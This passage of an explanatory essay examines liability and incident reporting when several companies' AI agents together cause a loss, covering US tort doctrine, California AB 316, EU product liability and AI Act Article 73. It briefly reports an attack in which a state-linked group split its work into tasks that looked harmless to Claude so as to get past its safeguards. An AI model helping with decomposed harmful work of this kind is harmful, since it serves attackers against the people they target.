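An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. American lawyers call this respondeat superior. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong, but a court could treat it like an employee and ask whether a competent human would have acted as it did. That test would help establish liability if X's agent had ignored an alarm, but not if every agent had followed a reasonable procedure.

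Srinivasan argues that the doctrine also fails because delegation between firms breaks the chain of authorisation. That seems too strong, because human agents appoint sub-agents too, and courts can ask whether the principal expressly or implicitly permitted it. A more serious obstacle is that Y's agent resembles an independent contractor more than an employee of X, and a client is usually not liable for a contractor's wrongs.

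### Sharing the bill

Suppose a court nevertheless finds all three firms liable and equally at fault. Under joint and several liability, the importer can collect the full $90,000 from any of them, and the firm that pays can then claim contributions from the others. Under proportional liability, each firm owes only its own $30,000 share. If one firm cannot pay, the other two bear its share under the first rule, and the importer bears it under the second.

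| Rule | Importer receives if all can pay | Importer receives if Z is bankrupt | X and Y each bear if Z is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $90,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| Proportional | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses but only proportionally liable for non-economic ones such as pain and suffering.

Joint liability gives a wealthy firm a reason to check whom its agents deal with, because it may have to pay for the others' mistakes, but also a reason to avoid small partners, however careful they are. Proportional liability removes both incentives and leaves the claimant with the risk that a liable firm goes bankrupt. Neither rule helps a claimant who cannot show that anyone is liable.

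### When nobody can identify the cause

Now suppose one of the three agents wrongly switched the freezer off, and nobody kept a record of which one. Based on the other evidence, the probability is 50% that it was X's agent, 30% that it was Y's and 20% that it was Z's. In an ordinary civil case, the importer has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the loss. The probability is not above 50% for any firm, so the importer receives nothing.

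A court could instead divide the damages in proportion to the probability that each firm's agent caused the harm, so X would pay $45,000, Y $27,000 and Z $18,000. The importer is fully compensated, but two of the firms pay for harm their agents did not cause. Over many cases, each firm pays for roughly the harm its agents cause, if the probabilities are accurate.

Courts already make exceptions for some cases of this kind. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not show whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. The rule depends on both having been careless, so it would not apply if only one of the three agents sent a bad command, because the other two firms did nothing wrong.

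In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court dealt with a much larger group of possible defendants. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug given to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the DES her mother took.

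Market-share liability could fit a population of interchangeable agents. Suppose several firms run the same flawed agent through a shared login, one agent deletes a customer's files, and nobody can tell whose it was. A firm with 60% of the traffic would pay 60% of the loss. But a firm that had given its agent stricter instructions would pay at the same rate as a careless one.

The rule doesn't fit the original loss of the fish, because X, Y and Z offered different services and everybody knows what each agent did. It doesn't fit the database outage either, because the operator knows that all four agents contributed. The importer cannot show fault, whereas Sindell could not identify which manufacturer had caused her injury.

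### California's AB 316

The California Assembly's privacy committee, in its analysis *AB 316* (2025), warned that AI systems can behave in ways that developers and users do not foresee, so courts may struggle to apply tests based on foreseeability and blame. The legislature responded with section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which since 1 January 2026 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

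X therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that its agent acted independently. But the importer still has to prove its case, because the section allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. An analysis for the California Legislature reports that the Senate added amendments to make this clear. X can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the three agents would do together, and this argument may often let it avoid liability.

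Srinivasan criticises the statute for not specifying which of several companies loses the defence. As worded, it denies the defence to every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI in question. It is less clear whether X "used" Z's agent when Y's agent called it without X's knowledge. The statute also has no rule for dividing the loss, so ordinary comparative fault law applies.

### Product liability in the European Union

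The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024. It covers products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, so as of October 2026, national laws based on the 1985 directive still apply. The new directive expressly includes software. Under it, courts must judge a product partly by the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An agent that works well alone could therefore be defective because of how it interacts with other agents.

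The directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once a claimant has presented a plausible case. The court must presume a defect if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

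The importer cannot use these rules, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It covers death, injury, loss of private data, and damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient who fell ill because medicine had spoiled in the same way could sue. If several firms were liable to her, she could collect the whole sum from any of them. A small software supplier and the manufacturer using its component can agree in advance that the manufacturer will not reclaim the damages from the supplier.

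Business claimants such as the importer have to rely on national contract and negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

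### Reporting serious incidents

Incident reporting is meant to warn the authorities much sooner than a lawsuit, which often comes years after a loss. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must report a serious incident to the national authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights.

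The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the harm:

| Incident | Days after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement across several EU countries | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other serious incidents | 15 |

The provider then has to investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changes to log files among such alterations. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, would have to tell the provider about an incident within 24 hours. If the provider did not reply within another 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's duties.

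Neither running example would lead to a report. The spoiled fish may count as serious harm to property, but looking after cargo is not normally a high-risk use under the Act. The database outage would not be reported because it is reversible.

### Does the guidance assume a single system?

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system causes one incident. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the value of shares briefly fell by nearly a trillion dollars. They also cite an attack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group divided its work into tasks that looked harmless to Claude, none of which was clearly a reportable incident on its own.

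The draft's examples support the criticism. In each of its four examples of indirect causation, one AI system misleads a person or organisation, such as a doctor or an employer. But the definitions are broader, because the draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which under the Act includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

The draft's definition of a cause is a greater weakness. An incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Suppose three high-risk systems contributed to a serious harm in the way that X's, Y's and Z's agents contributed to the loss of the fish. Each is a but-for cause, so all three providers have to report. But if four high-risk systems together overloaded a hospital's database, as the four agents overloaded theirs, each provider could say that the harm would have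 happened without its system. A provider might be right not to report, although an authority could argue that the harm would have taken a different concrete form. The Commission could fix this by requiring a report from any provider whose system was part of a group that caused the harm.

Even if every provider reports, the authorities may not be able to combine the reports. Nugteren notes that each provider sees only its own logs. Information about the underlying model goes to the Commission's AI Office, while information about a high-risk system goes to national authorities. The 2026 amendments help a little because, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, providers of the high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises will report to that office. Nugteren proposes guidance on when providers must investigate together and what they must share, starting with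 voluntary trials. Like Fernández Ashman and colleagues, she also wants a way for users and researchers to report incidents, since an outsider may notice a pattern that appears in no single firm's logs.

### What applies now

The Commission had to issue final guidance by 2 August 2025. It published the draft that September and invited comments until 7 November. Its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), still had only the draft in May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Guidance of this kind interprets the Act and does not bind the courts, although Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026.

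In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the resulting dates. Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. The rules defining high-risk systems, and most of the duties attached to those systems, apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

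Article 73 was not postponed, so it formally applies already. But its reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply yet, so providers seem to have nothing to report under it before December 2027. Systems already on the market by the new dates mostly stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly.

The postponement also delays the Act's record-keeping duties. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were designed for individual systems and do not require a common format that would let an investigator combine three firms' logs.

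Separate rules already cover providers of the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and a 60-day deadline for a final report after an incident is resolved. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. They consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. In California, developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

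### Logging every handoff

Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every handoff between agents. Each entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. The importer could then show who waited, for how long, and which firm switched off a freezer.

The benefit depends on the kind of harm. A handoff log would identify the culprit in the freezer case, but in the original case it would show only that all three agents worked as designed. The four agents at the database never hand anything to one another, so the duty would produce no record of their combined effect. The operator's count of requests would provide that evidence.

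Poor records protect a careless firm, so the duty to keep records would need a penalty for gaps. A court could presume that a missing entry would have supported the claimant, much as the revised Product Liability Directive penalises a defendant that refuses to disclose evidence. For a small firm, the fixed cost of a compliant logging system could matter more than the cost of storage. Exempting small firms would leave a gap in every chain that included one, so giving them free standard software and requiring less detail for low-risk tasks would be better.

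### A presumption against the coordinating firm

Srinivasan also suggests that the developer of the coordinating agent could be presumed primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The importer would sue X without having to trace the whole chain. X could recover money from Y and Z under its contracts with them, and would have a reason to demand logs and check delays before its agent delegated anything.

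Reed and colleagues, however, argue that placing the full burden on one party in an AI supply chain makes it liable for things it cannot know or control. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but give other parties duties that match their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. X may be a start-up whose agent depends on two much larger companies that refuse to negotiate. The presumption could also fall on the wrong firm. If X only runs an agent that another company developed, the developer may have had no say in which partners X permitted.

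Firms might also redesign their agents to avoid being the coordinator. If three agents passed a task around as equals, the claimant would have no obvious defendant. The same is true of the four agents at the database. A presumption against the firm that accepted the customer's task would be harder to avoid. A firm with complete logs should be able to rebut it easily, so that X is not worse off for keeping them.

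### Compulsory insurance and common funds

A presumption is of little use if the firm it falls on is bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would make sure that a solvent insurer covered every agent. It could also improve safety, because insurers can charge lower premiums to firms that test their agents, limit delegation and keep good logs.

Claims may arrive together, which makes them harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $90,000 claim. The expected cost is $900 per firm per year. If the claims are independent, in most years the insurer will receive between 4 and 16 claims and pay out at most about $1.4 million. If one shared model causes all the claims, the insurer will pay $90 million in about one year in a hundred and nothing in the others. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs much larger reserves, and premiums would have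 to cover them.

The insurers Great American, AIG and W.R. Berkley have already sought to exclude AI-related liabilities from their cover, according to Fernández Ashman and colleagues. If insurance were compulsory and insurers did not offer it at a reasonable price, small firms would have to leave the market. A state guarantee for the largest losses would keep cover available, but it would also reduce insurers' incentive to charge more for dependence on a single model.

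Liability insurance pays only when the insured firm is liable, so it would not help the importer if nobody was at fault. A common fund, financed by a levy on all firms that run agents, could help. It would compensate people whose losses came from several agents, and nobody would have to establish which firm was to blame. The claimant would not need to sue, and the fund could also cover the database's users.

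The main objection to a fund is that it weakens each firm's incentive to prevent losses. If 1,000 firms pay equal levies, a $90,000 loss costs each of them $90, so a firm that could prevent the loss for $1,000 would save only $90. Charging firms by the number of requests would be fairer, but a firm with a cautious agent would still pay as much as a firm with a reckless one that handled the same number. The fund could reduce the problem by reclaiming payments from any firm later shown to be at fault, but it would need the same handoff logs that a court would.
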